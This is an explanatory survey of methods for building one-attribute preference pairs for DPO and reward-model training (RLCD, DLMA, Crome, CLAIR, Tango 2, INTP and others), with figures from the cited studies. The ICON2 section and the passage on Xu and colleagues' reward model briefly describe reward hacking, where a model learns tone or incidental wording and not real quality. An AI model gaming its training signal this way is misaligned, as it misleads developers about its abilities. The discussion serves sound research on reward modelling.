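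Training on one attribute can change others because they share parameters in a neural network. The parameters that determine how a synthesiser pronounces "bass" also influence its voice and pace, so an update meant for the vowel can alter all three. Keeping the pace equal within a pair removes any systematic reason for it to change, but it may still change. After training, developers still have to measure the attributes they held fixed as well as the one they targeted.

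### Randomising the confounds instead

A developer can also let length vary, as long as it is unrelated to accuracy. For each pair, a coin toss could decide whether the accurate or the inaccurate answer is longer. *What Catches the Eye?* (2026), a study of people's taste in infographics, uses this kind of design. Its software chose every attribute of both pictures at random, and the study relied on the number of comparisons, about 780 from 65 participants, to balance them.

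Random differences in length between accurate and inaccurate answers average out only over many pairs. If the accurate answer is longer or shorter by 1 unit at random, the average length difference over $n$ pairs is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$. That is 0.1 after 100 pairs and 0.01 after 10,000, so reducing the imbalance tenfold takes 100 times as many pairs. With 25 independent confounds of equal weight, the combined influence is five times that of one, and reducing it to the level of a single confound takes 25 times as many pairs. If the two answers in each pair are the same length, there is no length imbalance, however few pairs there are.

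Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomisation as the gold standard for collecting preferences. If a coin flip determines which of two ordinary recordings gets the wrong pronunciation, even properties that nobody thought to list, such as a faint hum, are equally likely to be in the preferred or the rejected recording. Unlike equal-length pairs, randomised pairs also correct a model that has started to favour length, because the longer answer loses half the time.

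The two methods combine well, since a developer can hold fixed whatever is easy to control and randomise the rest. Neither method removes a side effect of the change itself. For example, if every deliberately wrong pronunciation comes with a click, the click will always be in the rejected recording. Edits by language models also often alter more than the intended attribute.

Constructed labels avoid one confound from outside the pair. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) describes preference data as an experiment in which the pair is the treatment, the rater's choice is the outcome, and the prompt can influence both. Confounding becomes a problem when raters write their own prompts, because people who ask different questions may also want different things from an answer.

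Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated an extreme case with two groups. One group asked for help and judged the answers on helpfulness, while the other tried to provoke harmful answers and judged them on harmlessness. Three reward models trained on these data all scored just under 55% when applying one group's standard to the other group's prompts. When the label is constructed, no rater picks the winner, but the person who designs the pairs still decides what counts as better.

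### From edited reviews to edited answers

The idea of changing one thing and keeping the rest comes from work on text classifiers, where it is called counterfactual data augmentation. A counterfactual example is a real example altered just enough to change its correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, cite a 2018 program that swapped gendered words, so that a sentence about a doctor who "ran because he is late" also appeared with "she". For subtler changes, they asked crowdworkers to rewrite film reviews so that a negative verdict became positive or the reverse, without altering anything unnecessarily.

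A small neural network trained on the original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly, but only 55.7% of those rewritten to reverse the verdict. A network trained only on rewritten reviews scored 89.1% on rewritten reviews and 62.5% on originals. Trained on both, it scored 81.7% on originals and 92.0% on rewrites. In the original reviews, a film's genre helps to predict the verdict. Once every review of a horror film exists in a positive and a negative version, genre no longer helps, and the network has to use the words that express an opinion. BERT, a larger language model already trained on a great deal of other text, was less easily misled even without the rewritten reviews.

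Each rewrite took about five minutes and cost 65 cents, which is within the range that developers pay for a human preference label. The method therefore saves money only if a program or a model makes the change. People can also differ on what the minimal edit is. When two people rewrote the same review, the places they changed overlapped by only about a quarter.

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) explains why results from such data have been mixed. If two features of a text are both useful for classifying it and the editors change only one, the other appears unchanged under both labels, so the classifier learns to ignore it. Joshi and He proved that, for a linear model and under simplifying assumptions about the data, the edited examples do more harm than good when the edited features carry less than about 77% of the useful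 signal.

The same pattern appeared in a real language model that had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. Compared with training on the same number of ordinary examples, training on examples that editors had changed by inserting words raised accuracy on that kind of edit from 75% to 79%. But it lowered accuracy from 69% to 55% on examples where the answer depended on a negation.

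This problem should affect preference pairs less. A classifier learns from each version separately, so a feature that the edits never change is equally common under both labels, and its weight falls towards zero. In a preference pair the feature cancels, so in the linear case its weight doesn't change. It is still useful to vary the kinds of edit. With the size of the training set fixed, Joshi and He found that more kinds of edit led to higher accuracy on a separate dataset.

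### Adding pairs that should tie

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) introduces Crome, a method that creates preference data by editing one attribute of an answer at a time. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a question good, such as factual accuracy or relevance, then rewrites an existing answer to make it better or worse on one of them. The direction of the edit determines which of the two answers is labelled as preferred.

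Crome also uses pairs that should tie. It takes two answers to one question and attaches both to an unrelated question, for which they are equally useless. If the reward model still prefers the answer with bullet points, it must be rewarding the bullet points for their own sake. The loss for such a pair is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(d) + \log \sigma(-d)\big]$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two predicted rewards. The loss is smallest at $d = 0$, so training pushes the two scores together. Unlike the edited pairs, the ties give the model a direct reason to ignore length, formatting and other superficial properties.

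Srivastava and colleagues also prove that one-attribute edits can recover the true reward. They assume that every attribute is either present or absent, that the reward depends on only a few of the relevant attributes and their combinations, and that an edit leaves all superficial attributes untouched. The number of edited pairs needed then grows only with the logarithm of the number of superficial attributes, so even thousands of these attributes would require few extra pairs.

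The proof is limited because it relies on choosing, among all the weights that fit the data, those with the smallest total size. The pairs don't determine the weights on superficial attributes, so this rule sets them to zero. The products of relevant and superficial attributes, such as accuracy × length, do not cancel and depend on the same rule. Srivastava and colleagues also acknowledge that real edits change some superficial attributes, contrary to the proof's assumption, and this is one of their reasons for adding ties.

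A reward model built on Google's Gemma 2 9B scored 81.2% on RewardBench after ordinary training and 87.8% with Crome. RewardBench is a set of answer pairs for which the better answer is known. Most of the improvement came from questions about safety, where the score rose from 77.5% to 87.1%, and reasoning, where it rose from 85.9% to 94.4%. Training on edited pairs without ties did worse than every version that included ties, as expected from the algebra.

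But the comparison doesn't isolate the value of one-attribute edits, because Crome keeps the original preference data and adds only new pairs that are difficult for an ordinary reward model. It also trains reward models, so its evidence about generators is indirect. When Srivastava and colleagues used the reward models to pick the best of 32 answers, GPT-4 as judge preferred Crome's pick 45% of the time and the ordinary model's pick 22%, with the rest tied.

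Other researchers keep the pairs unchanged and modify the reward model or the labels. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into factors that should affect the reward and factors that should not, such as length. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) asks people to explain their choices and uses the explanations to identify the attribute that mattered, which can work even when several attributes differ. But explanations require more work from raters, so they are a poor fit for a low-resource setting.

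### Holding the solution strategy fixed

The attribute held fixed can be as broad as a method of reasoning. A solution to a mathematics problem can fail because the strategy was unsuitable or because the solver made a mistake carrying it out. If a correct solution that uses a clumsy strategy is preferred to an incorrect solution that uses a good one, the label does not show whether to change the strategy or to take more care.

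Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026), in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization*, make a formal case for separating the two. They had a model solve each of 450 problems with eight strategies, such as working backwards or trying numerical values, which allows 28 pairs per problem. Only seven of those pairs include the best strategy. For $K$ strategies the share is

$$\frac{K-1}{K(K-1)/2} = \frac{2}{K}$$

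or 25% when $K = 8$. The other pairs only rank inferior strategies against each other. A middling strategy loses to the best one and beats a bad one, so DPO pushes its probability down in one pair and up in another.

A model can satisfy both labels by ranking the three strategies in order, although Mohsin and colleagues describe these updates as conflicting. The calculation shows only that mixed pairs waste much of the training signal. The cancellation argument gives a better reason to hold the strategy fixed, because when both responses use the same strategy, the label can reflect only how well the model carried it out.

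The method therefore has two stages. The model first learns from the seven pairs that compare the best strategy with each alternative. It then learns from pairs that, according to the main description, compare two attempts at the same strategy, usually an original solution and a repaired version. The labels come from a judge that scores all the solutions, not from how the pairs were built. On one set of test problems, the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model rose from 64.2% to 66.1% after the first stage and to 69.8% after the second.

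The second gain is weak evidence for holding the strategy fixed, because most of the pairs in that stage mixed strategies. Of the 2,680 pairs, 1,989 compare two original solutions, which must use different strategies because each problem had only one original solution per strategy. A fair test would train the same model once on same-strategy pairs and once on an equal number of mixed-strategy pairs.

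## Changing what the generator is given

The most direct way to build a one-attribute pair is to run the same generator twice and change one thing in its input or settings. For the "bass" pair, a developer runs the synthesiser once with the ordinary script and once with a phonetic spelling of the wrong pronunciation. Both recordings go into the dataset under the ordinary script, because that is the only kind the synthesiser will receive in use.

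The changed input can also have side effects, such as a flat tone whenever the synthesiser reads an unfamiliar spelling, and these don't average out over many pairs. A good change therefore affects the target attribute strongly and everything else weakly.

### Opposite instructions for text

Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *RLCD*, used this approach to make a language model less harmful, more helpful and better at outlining stories. They started with LLaMA, Meta's open language model, which had not yet been trained on instructions or preferences, and collected about 40,000 prompts for each task. To reduce harm, they made two variants of every prompt by adding a note in brackets just before the answer, describing it as harmless in one variant and harmful in the other. LLaMA answered both, and they labelled the answer to the "harmless" variant as chosen without anyone reading either.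 They then trained a reward model on the pairs and used it to train LLaMA by reinforcement learning. They did not test DPO, but it could use the same pairs.

They give two rules for writing the variants. The encouraging variant must be more likely to produce the attribute, and the two variants should otherwise look as similar as possible. In their experience, the second rule often deserves more attention because the model amplifies even a one-word contrast. For harmlessness, they wrote 16 pairs of phrases and drew one pair at random each time, which keeps the side effects of any single phrase out of most preference pairs.

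The main comparison was with judge-labelled pairs, for which LLaMA generated two answers to the same unmodified prompt and then judged which was better. The two answers are often about equally good or bad, so the verdict is mostly noise. In one example, a user wanted to insult someone publicly and both answers went along with it, but the judge still favoured one by 58% to 42%. With the contrasting prompts, one answer warned against the insult and the other encouraged it.

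The table compares models trained on the two kinds of pair. People scored 200 comparisons per task, on a scale where the two models' scores add up to 9, and GPT-4 picked the winner in 1,000. The sizes refer to the LLaMA model that made the pairs, in billions of parameters. The model trained on them always had 7 billion.

| Task | 7B, human scores | 7B, GPT-4 prefers RLCD | 30B, human scores | 30B, GPT-4 prefers RLCD |
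|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 5.62 to 3.38 | 84.8% | 4.71 to 4.29 | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness | 5.88 to 3.12 | 85.4% | 4.51 to 4.49 | 47.8% |
| Story outlines | 5.97 to 3.03 | 78.5% | 4.76 to 4.24 | 35.9% |

RLCD won easily when the 7B model made the pairs, but lost most of its lead when the 30B model made them. The labels were a large part of the reason, because the 7B model could write a good and a bad answer on request but could not reliably tell them apart afterwards. In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues kept the answers from the contrasting prompts but replaced the constructed labels with LLaMA's own judgements. With the 7B model's pairs, GPT-4 preferred the model trained on constructed labels in 76% to 89% of comparisons, depending on the task and the quality judged. With the 30B model's pairs, it did so in 36% to 55%.

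Constructed labels are therefore most useful where judges are weak. Current judges are far better than LLaMA-30B at assessing English text, so RLCD would probably have little advantage there. Speech and languages with little training data may be closer to the 7B case, where the judge was weak.

The constructed labels were also far from perfect. On 2,000 human-labelled pairs, the 7B version of RLCD's reward model agreed with people 64.4% of the time about helpfulness but only 52.4% about harmlessness, barely better than chance. It compared well on harmlessness mainly because the reward model trained on judge-labelled pairs agreed with people 35.6% of the time.

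### Checking a pair with the prompts that made it

A model can ignore an instruction to be harmful, or give a poor answer despite an instruction to be helpful. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*, call their remedy DLMA. It generates pairs as RLCD does, then uses the same two prompts to estimate how far apart the answers are. Write $p_+$ for the encouraging prompt, $p_-$ for the discouraging one and $q$ for the user's question. The score is

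$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(y_w \mid p_-, q)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid p_+, q)}{\pi(y_l \mid p_-, q)}$$

where $\pi$ is the language model that wrote the answers. An answer that is much more probable after the encouraging prompt than after the discouraging one presumably has more of the attribute. Suppose the chosen answer has a log-probability of −50 after $p_+$ and −54 after $p_-$, a difference of 4. If the rejected answer has −60 and −57, its difference is −3, and $R$ is 7. A negative $R$ suggests that the pair came out backwards.

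DLMA subtracts this score from the scaled margin in the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DLMA}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta m - \beta_1\, \text{clip}(R)\big)$$

Here $\beta_1$ sets the influence of the score, and clipping keeps $R$ within fixed limits. With $\beta_1 = 0.1$ and no clipping, a pair with $R = 7$ starts training at a weight of 0.67 and a pair with $R = -7$ at 0.33, instead of the usual 0.5. The doubtful pair, with the negative score, has less influence, but the loss doesn't reverse its label.

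Liu and colleagues tested DLMA on Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 judging the answers to questions that invite harmful responses. DLMA beat a version without the score by 30% to 17%, with 53% tied, and a version that drew both answers from the same prompt by 53% to 24%. The contrasting prompts therefore seem to have contributed more than the score. DLMA beat DPO trained on human-labelled pairs by 45% to 34% and was about level with reinforcement learning from human feedback, at 40% to 38%.

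The score can detect occasional failures, such as when the model disregards the discouraging prompt. It is much less useful for detecting systematic side effects, because it depends on the same model and the same prompts. If the encouraging prompt makes the model write "I'm happy to help", that phrase is more probable after $p_+$ and raises $R$, even if the answer is no better.

### Do opposite instructions teach the wrong thing?

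In *ICON2*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that contrasting prompts invite reward hacking, in which a model learns to satisfy the training signal without acquiring the quality that signal is meant to reward. An instruction to be helpful may add politeness and an instruction to be unhelpful may produce curt answers, so the policy can tell chosen responses from rejected ones by tone alone.

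They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on such pairs. The margin was positive for 98% of pairs after 100 steps, and later for 99%. But the model hardly improved on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 requests on which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 5.59% to 5.90%. For Alibaba's Qwen2 7B, it fell from 9.95% to 9.75%.

The lack of improvement is stronger evidence than the high accuracy, because a policy would also quickly learn to separate pairs with a large, real difference in quality. The result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because Yang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues mostly tested the attribute named in their prompts, while AlpacaEval measures the general quality of answers from models that already follow instructions. An answer written to be unhelpful may also contain mistakes that such a model rarely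 makes, so the model would gain little from learning to avoid them.

The wording of the prompts probably matters too. The broadest prompts in *ICON2* ask for answers that are helpful, truthful, safe, interesting and specific, among other qualities, or for answers with the opposite qualities. A pair built from them would differ in more than a dozen attributes, whereas Yang and colleagues advise keeping the two prompts nearly identical.

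Chen and colleagues instead change the model's internal state while it writes. They first run the model on 1,024 instructions, once with each contrasting prompt, and record the activations, which are the vectors of numbers that each layer of the network computes. Subtracting one set from the other shows how the prompts change the activations. Principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the main direction of variation in a set of vectors, reduces these differences to one direction $u^l$ for each layer $l$. The model then answers new instructions without either prompt, while a program shifts its activations $z^l$ at every token:

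$$\hat{z}^l = z^l + \gamma\, u^l$$

The strength $\gamma$ is 0.1 for the chosen answer and −0.05 for the rejected one, and the shift applies only to layers 10 to 20. With these pairs, Llama 3 reached 16.07% on AlpacaEval and Qwen2 reached 17.24%. After 100 steps, the margin was positive for only about 70% of pairs, so the two answers in each pair were harder to tell apart.

Increasing the strength makes the label more reliable but the difference between the answers more obvious. Chen and colleagues held the strength at 0.1 for the chosen answers, varied it for the rejected ones, and scored both with a separate reward model. The reward model rated the chosen answer higher in 87.2% of pairs at −0.01, 93.5% at −0.05 and 99.8% at −0.5. They settled on −0.05 because it kept the label right in more than 90% of pairs without making the difference too obvious. This tuning needs a judge, but 100 instructions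 were enough to find the best setting.

A more elaborate version of the method, which also selects the instructions, brought Llama 3 to 23.22%. Much of that gain came from the instructions. When Chen and colleagues used the same instructions for both methods, steering scored 0.8 to 2.9 points higher than sampling five answers and ranking them with a reward model. Steering was also cheaper, at $149 against $270 for the full dataset. However, the directions come from contrasting prompts, so they may include some of the same differences in tone. Steering also requires access to the model's activations, which commercial services rarely provide.

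### Wrong captions for sound

A sound generator takes a caption, so the equivalent change is to give it a wrong one. Majumder and colleagues built most of the pairs for Tango 2 this way. They selected 14,000 varied captions from AudioCaps, a collection of captioned sound clips, and had GPT-4 write five similar but inaccurate versions of each. For instance, "People cheering and race cars racing by" became "Crowd applauding and bicycles speeding past." The original Tango model generated one clip from each caption with the same settings. Each pair contains a clip from the original caption and a clip from an inaccurate version, both labelled with the original caption.

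For captions that describe a sequence of sounds, GPT-4 was also told to change the order, but it did not always do so. The original caption in the example was "A man is speaking then a sewing machine briefly turns on and off." Of the five new captions, two reversed the order, and two replaced the man with a woman or the sewing machine with a blender. The fifth, "The sound of a sewing machine is heard after a man's voice", kept the original order, so a clip that matched it should not be treated as the rejected one in a pair.

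Majumder and colleagues therefore filtered the pairs with CLAP, a model that converts audio and text into vectors and measures their similarity. They kept a pair only if the chosen clip matched the original caption well, and matched it better than the rejected clip did. They also discarded pairs in which the clips were too close or too far apart, and required the results from two versions of CLAP to agree. Each pair's label thus comes from the caption, but the pair is kept only if the CLAP scores support that label. Errors in the metric could still let mislabelled pairs through, for example if the similarity score responds weakly to the order of sounds.

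After filtering, 15,025 pairs remained:

| Source of the rejected clip | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Caption with wrong content | 4,544 |
| Caption with altered sequence | 4,752 |
| Original caption, different numbers of denoising steps | 3,004 |
| Original caption, same settings | 2,725 |

For the last two rows, Tango made four clips from one caption, and CLAP alone decided which was best.

Training took about three and a half hours on two graphics processors, starting with one pass of ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen clips. Human raters then scored clips for 50 captions, a small sample, on a five-point scale. Average relevance to the caption rose from 3.77 for Tango to 4.07 for Tango 2, and sound quality from 3.81 to 3.99. The CLAP score also rose, from 0.54 to 0.57, but this is not fully independent evidence because CLAP had also selected the training pairs.

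Fréchet audio distance (FAD), which compares the overall statistics of generated clips with those of real recordings, got worse, rising from 2.51 to 2.69 (lower is better). On captions that describe a sequence, it rose from 2.55 to 3.29, even though raters found the clips more relevant. On other captions it fell from 3.04 to 2.84. It is unclear whether the altered sequences caused the overall rise, because every reduced version of the dataset gave a lower FAD than the full one, including a version that kept them. More pairs also mean more updates, so the full dataset may have moved the model further from its starting point.

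Without any altered captions, the CLAP score stayed at Tango's original 0.54. With only altered captions, it rose to 0.56 and FAD fell to 2.47. This favours the altered captions, but they also supplied more pairs (9,296 against 5,729 for the other method), and a fair test would use equal numbers. The error rate for putting sounds in the right order barely fell, from 0.882 for Tango to 0.870 for Tango 2.

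### Misspelt scripts for speech

Zhang and colleagues soon applied the same idea to speech, citing Tango 2 as a precedent for the respelled and repunctuated texts in their dataset, INTP. For respelling, they told the language model DeepSeek-V3 to attack a speech synthesiser by replacing words with spellings the synthesiser would probably misread, such as "pan duh" for "panda". For repunctuation, a program changed the punctuation. Adding commas to "A panda eats shoots and leaves", for example, changes the pauses and turns two nouns into verbs.

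INTP contains 251,511 pairs:

| Type of pair | Number |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 52,707 |
| Text with repeated words | 55,346 |
| Mixed Chinese and English text | 49,216 |
| Respelled text for the rejected recording | 47,883 |
| Repunctuated text for the rejected recording | 46,359 |

In the first three rows, the label comes from word error rate. The last two rows, which make up 37% of the dataset, have constructed labels. But about half of the constructed pairs combine recordings from two synthesisers, which can differ in much more than pronunciation.

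Zhang and colleagues had listeners check two samples of pairs. The first had 300 pairs from four synthesisers, and listeners marked whether each recording read its script without added, missing or mispronounced words. Depending on the synthesiser, 73% to 100% of chosen recordings passed, against 16% to 75% of rejected ones. In the second, listeners compared the naturalness of the two recordings in each of 1,000 pairs. They preferred the chosen recording in 72% of pairs, the rejected one in 13% and neither in 15%. Both samples support the labels based on word error rate, but they came from the ordinary-text part of the dataset, so they show little about whether the respelled scripts produced the intended errors.

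A training experiment gives better evidence about the altered scripts. Zhang and colleagues trained a synthesiser called ARS on the same chosen recordings each time and varied only the source of the rejected ones. They also tried ordinary fine-tuning with no rejected recordings. The table shows word error rate (lower is better) and how closely the synthetic voice matches the target speaker's (higher is better). The cross-lingual column covers scripts in a different language from the speaker's sample.

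| Training | Average word error rate (%) | Cross-lingual word error rate (%) | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.47 | 19.76 | 0.683 |
| Chosen recordings only | 22.32 | 17.25 | 0.680 |
| Rejected by word error rate | 16.76 | 9.66 | 0.693 |
| Rejected from respelled scripts | 16.05 | 8.24 | 0.679 |
| Rejected from repunctuated scripts | 18.37 | 10.94 | 0.684 |

Most of the improvement came from the rejected recordings. Fine-tuning on the chosen ones alone lowered the average error rate by about 2 points, while adding respelled recordings lowered it by more than 8. Respelling also did slightly better than selection by word error rate, even though the test used word error rate too, which favoured selection.

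The results suggest that training on exaggerated errors can help to correct ordinary ones, even though a synthesiser would rarely say "pan duh" when given the correct script. Respelling was less effective on tongue twisters and repeated words, where it lowered the error rate from 20.03% to 17.76%. Training on text with repeated words lowered it to 12.88%, so the pairs need to resemble the cases in which the synthesiser fails. Training on respelled pairs also slightly reduced voice similarity, from 0.683 to 0.679, and from 0.630 to 0.617 on cross-lingual scripts, although respelling was meant to leave the voice unchanged.

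Zhang and colleagues trained five synthesisers on the whole dataset, and average word error rate fell for all of them. Two of the five, CosyVoice 2 and Ints, made fewer errors than the synthesisers used to record INTP. They still improved, CosyVoice 2 from 13.09% to 10.56% and Ints from 11.97% to 7.96%. A small group could therefore build pairs with an inexpensive synthesiser and use them to train a better one. Listeners also found all five more natural after training. Because the dataset combines constructed labels with labels from word error rate, these results don't isolate the effect of the altered scripts.

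### Changing the generator itself

A developer can also keep the prompt the same and change the model. *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (Xu, Rosset and colleagues, 2023) paired answers to 52,000 instructions from three OpenAI models of different strength, GPT-4, ChatGPT and the older InstructGPT, and always labelled the stronger model's answer as preferred. This requires no rater for the individual pairs, only confidence that one model is usually better. On a public leaderboard judged by a language model, GPT-4 beat InstructGPT 95.3% of the time and ChatGPT 83.5% of the time. By that measure, about 5% of the labels would be wrong when GPT-4 is paired with InstructGPT, and about 16% when it is paired with ChatGPT.

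The pairs worked well with DPO. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and then on GPT-4's until further fine-tuning stopped helping. The resulting model beat one trained only on ChatGPT's answers in 72.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. One pass of DPO on pairs of GPT-4 and InstructGPT answers raised this to 77.3%. In a separate comparison, these pairs worked better than pairs from models closer in strength, perhaps because they had the fewest wrong labels.

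But GPT-4 and InstructGPT differ in many ways, including accuracy, length, vocabulary and layout. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that people could prefer the stronger model's answer for many reasons. DPO moves the policy towards the stronger model on every attribute that differs. That is acceptable if the aim is to imitate the stronger model in general, but we can't tell from the pairs which differences made its answers better.

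Xu and colleagues also trained a reward model on the pairs and used it for reinforcement learning. The model trained this way lost every comparison. In one case, the reward model gave 34.6 points to a garbled response to a request for a vegan recipe and 22.2 to a coherent one. Xu and colleagues suspect that the reward model had learned incidental differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. Yang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on constructed pairs without a similar failure. This may be because the same model wrote both answers in each of their pairs, but the two experiments also differed in other ways.

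The stronger model does not have to be very good. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two answers even when the chosen one is weak, and so become better than its training data. It cites earlier work in which models improved by learning from pairs of wrong answers, with the less wrong one marked as chosen. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead teach the model to copy the weak answer, including its faults.

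A group with only a mediocre synthesiser can still build useful pairs by controlled variation. Even if both recordings of "bass" have the same metallic voice, the policy can learn the correct pronunciation from the difference between them. Pairing two synthesisers of different strength would teach it little about "bass" if both mispronounced the word. A developer who alters the script can target that error directly, as long as the synthesiser can pronounce the word correctly at least when given a phonetic spelling.

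## Editing the output

A developer can also make a pair by changing part of one finished output. For the "bass" pair, the developer takes a recording and replaces only the half-second in which the synthesiser says the word. The rest of the sound is then identical in both versions, which rarely happens with two separate runs of a synthesiser.

If the synthesiser mispronounced the word, the developer repairs the recording and uses the edited version as the chosen output. If the pronunciation was right, the developer damages the recording and uses the edited version as the rejected output. The label is known in both cases, provided that the edit worked.

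The direction of the edit affects how typical the two outputs are of the model being trained. When a developer repairs one of the model's own answers, the rejected output contains a mistake the model actually makes, but the chosen output is less typical because another model or a person wrote part of it. When a developer damages one of the model's own good answers, the chosen output is typical, but the rejected one may contain an error the model would hardly ever make, in which case DPO lowers a probability that was already low.

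A positive margin doesn't remove the difference in typicality between the model's own answer and the repaired one. If the model's own answer starts with a log-probability 10 nats higher, a margin of 5 still leaves it ahead by 5.

### Having a stronger model revise an answer

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a repair method called CLAIR. The model to be trained answers a prompt, and a stronger model revises the answer to make it clearer, more correct and more engaging while changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen answer and the original the rejected one. In one example, the first model answered that two of the five restaurants in a table were in Paris. The stronger model corrected this to three and mostly kept the outline of the answer.

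In the 2025 journal version, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared CLAIR with three other ways of making preference pairs, training Llama 3 8B Instruct with the same 32,000 prompts each time. For CLAIR, GPT-4 Turbo did the revising. In the first alternative, GPT-4 Turbo judged pairs of answers that Llama had written. The second used existing judged answers from other models, most of them weaker than Llama. The third paired Llama's answer with a new one from GPT-4 Turbo and always labelled the new one as chosen.

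The overlap between the two answers in a pair was measured with Jaccard similarity and Levenshtein distance. Jaccard similarity is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers divided by the number that appear in either. For example, "The bass player arrived late" and "The drummer arrived late" share three of their six distinct words, so their similarity is 50%. Levenshtein distance is the fewest characters that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one answer into the other.

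The table shows these figures and the percentage-point gain on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. The June and August versions of the test contain different questions. Before training, Llama scored 41.45% on the June version and 40.5% on the August version.

| Pairs | Jaccard (%) | Levenshtein | DPO, June | DPO, August | Best loss, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and its revision (CLAIR) | 43.11 | 1,108 | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 |
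| Two answers by Llama, judged | 39.06 | 1,258 | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 |
| Two answers by other models, judged | 18.05 | 1,203 | +1.10 | +4.30 | +2.70 |
| Llama's answer and a fresh GPT-4 Turbo answer | 24.35 | 1,607 | −5.00 | −3.10 | +2.45 |

The most informative comparison is between the first row and the last. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen answers in both, revising Llama's answer in one and starting afresh in the other. With DPO, training on the revised pairs gave scores 5.55 points higher on the June test and 8.15 points higher on the August test. Pairing a weak answer with a strong one written independently made Llama worse, even though the strong answers came from a much better model.

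The evidence for revision over judging is weaker. With DPO, CLAIR improved the model far less than judged pairs of Llama's own answers did on the June test, and about as much on the August test. Its gain of 7.65 points depended on anchored preference optimisation, a loss proposed with CLAIR that explicitly pushes up the chosen answer's probability. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a language model judges the answers, the judged pairs produced a larger gain than CLAIR even when each used its best loss (7.63 points against 5.08). All the MixEval-Hard gains are also somewhat inflated, because each comes from the best-scoring of 18 checkpoints saved during training.

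The revisions were not very small either. The average change was 1,108 characters, or several sentences, and two independent answers by Llama overlapped almost as much as an answer and its revision. DPO on the revised pairs lengthened Llama's answers by 966 characters on average, compared with 341 for the judged pairs. GPT-4 Turbo probably tended to lengthen the answers as it improved them, which would make length a confound.

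The difference in typicality is also clear in CLAIR, where Llama assigned a high probability to the original answers and a low one to the revisions. Training produced a positive margin on held-out pairs, but the originals remained more probable than the revisions.

### Repairing with a good answer as a guide

A reviser who sees only the flawed answer may correct the wrong thing. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging and Modeling Correlations in Pairwise Data for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore show GPT-4 both answers from an existing preference pair. GPT-4 rewrites the rejected answer, using the chosen one as a reference, and changes only the parts that are worse. For example, if a rejected solution to a mathematics problem sets out the right equation but multiplies wrongly, GPT-4 keeps the equation and corrects the multiplication, even if the chosen solution uses a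 different method. The corrected solution then replaces the original chosen one in the pair.

Their method, DPO-BMC, also changes the loss. Every token that is the same in both answers keeps a weight of 1, while a token that differs gets

$$1 + \min\!\left(\frac{1}{p},\, \delta\right)$$

where $p$ is the policy's current probability for that token and $\delta$ is a cap, with the best results at about 3. A changed token with a probability of 0.5 therefore counts three times as much as an unchanged one, and a changed token with a probability of 0.1 counts four times as much.

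Jiang and colleagues tested repair and damage in otherwise similar conditions. The first two results columns in the table show Llama 2 7B's average accuracy, first on four sets of general questions and then on four sets of mathematics problems. The last column shows Llama 3 8B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0. All five rows use the weighted loss.

| Edit | General questions (%) | Mathematics (%) | AlpacaEval 2.0 (%) |
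|---|---|---|---|
| None (original pairs) | 62.5 | 48.8 | 17.7 |
| Repair the rejected answer, with the chosen one as a guide | 65.1 | 49.6 | 22.4 |
| Repair the rejected answer, with no guide | 64.3 | 49.2 | 19.8 |
| Damage the chosen answer, with the rejected one as a guide | 64.6 | 48.7 | 18.9 |
| Damage the chosen answer, with no guide | 63.9 | 48.6 | 17.6 |

Repair worked better than damage on all three measures, and a guide helped with both. Damage without a guide helped on general questions but did no better than the original pairs elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that language models are poor at imitating the subtle errors of a real bad answer because they learn mostly from good text. The repaired answers were close in meaning to the original chosen answers, with a similarity of 0.88 (1 would mean identical). The damaged answers were less similar to the original rejected ones,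 at 0.73.

The repaired pairs also helped with ordinary DPO. Accuracy rose from 61.3% to 63.4% on general questions and from 48.3% to 49.1% on mathematics, and the length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate rose from 16.0% to 20.6%. Much of the AlpacaEval gain depends on that correction, because the uncorrected win rate fell from 14.8% to 14.4%. Llama 3's answers became about a quarter shorter, whereas answers got longer with CLAIR. On Arena-Hard, another chat test, the win rate fell slightly for Llama 3 and rose from 13.6% to 15.9% for Mistral 7B.

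Similarity between the chosen and rejected answers seems to help only when the remaining difference is the one that makes the chosen answer better. Jiang and colleagues sorted 60,000 ordinary pairs by edit distance, divided them into six equal groups and trained Llama 3 on each group with DPO. The win rate was lowest for the most similar pairs (7.7%), highest for the third group (10.5%) and 7.9% for the least similar pairs. Repairing the pairs improved the results in every group, for example from 7.7% to 10.8% in the most similar. They also created rejected answers by having the model continue from the opening of the chosen answer. These pairs overlapped by design but gave slightly worse results than ordinary pairs.

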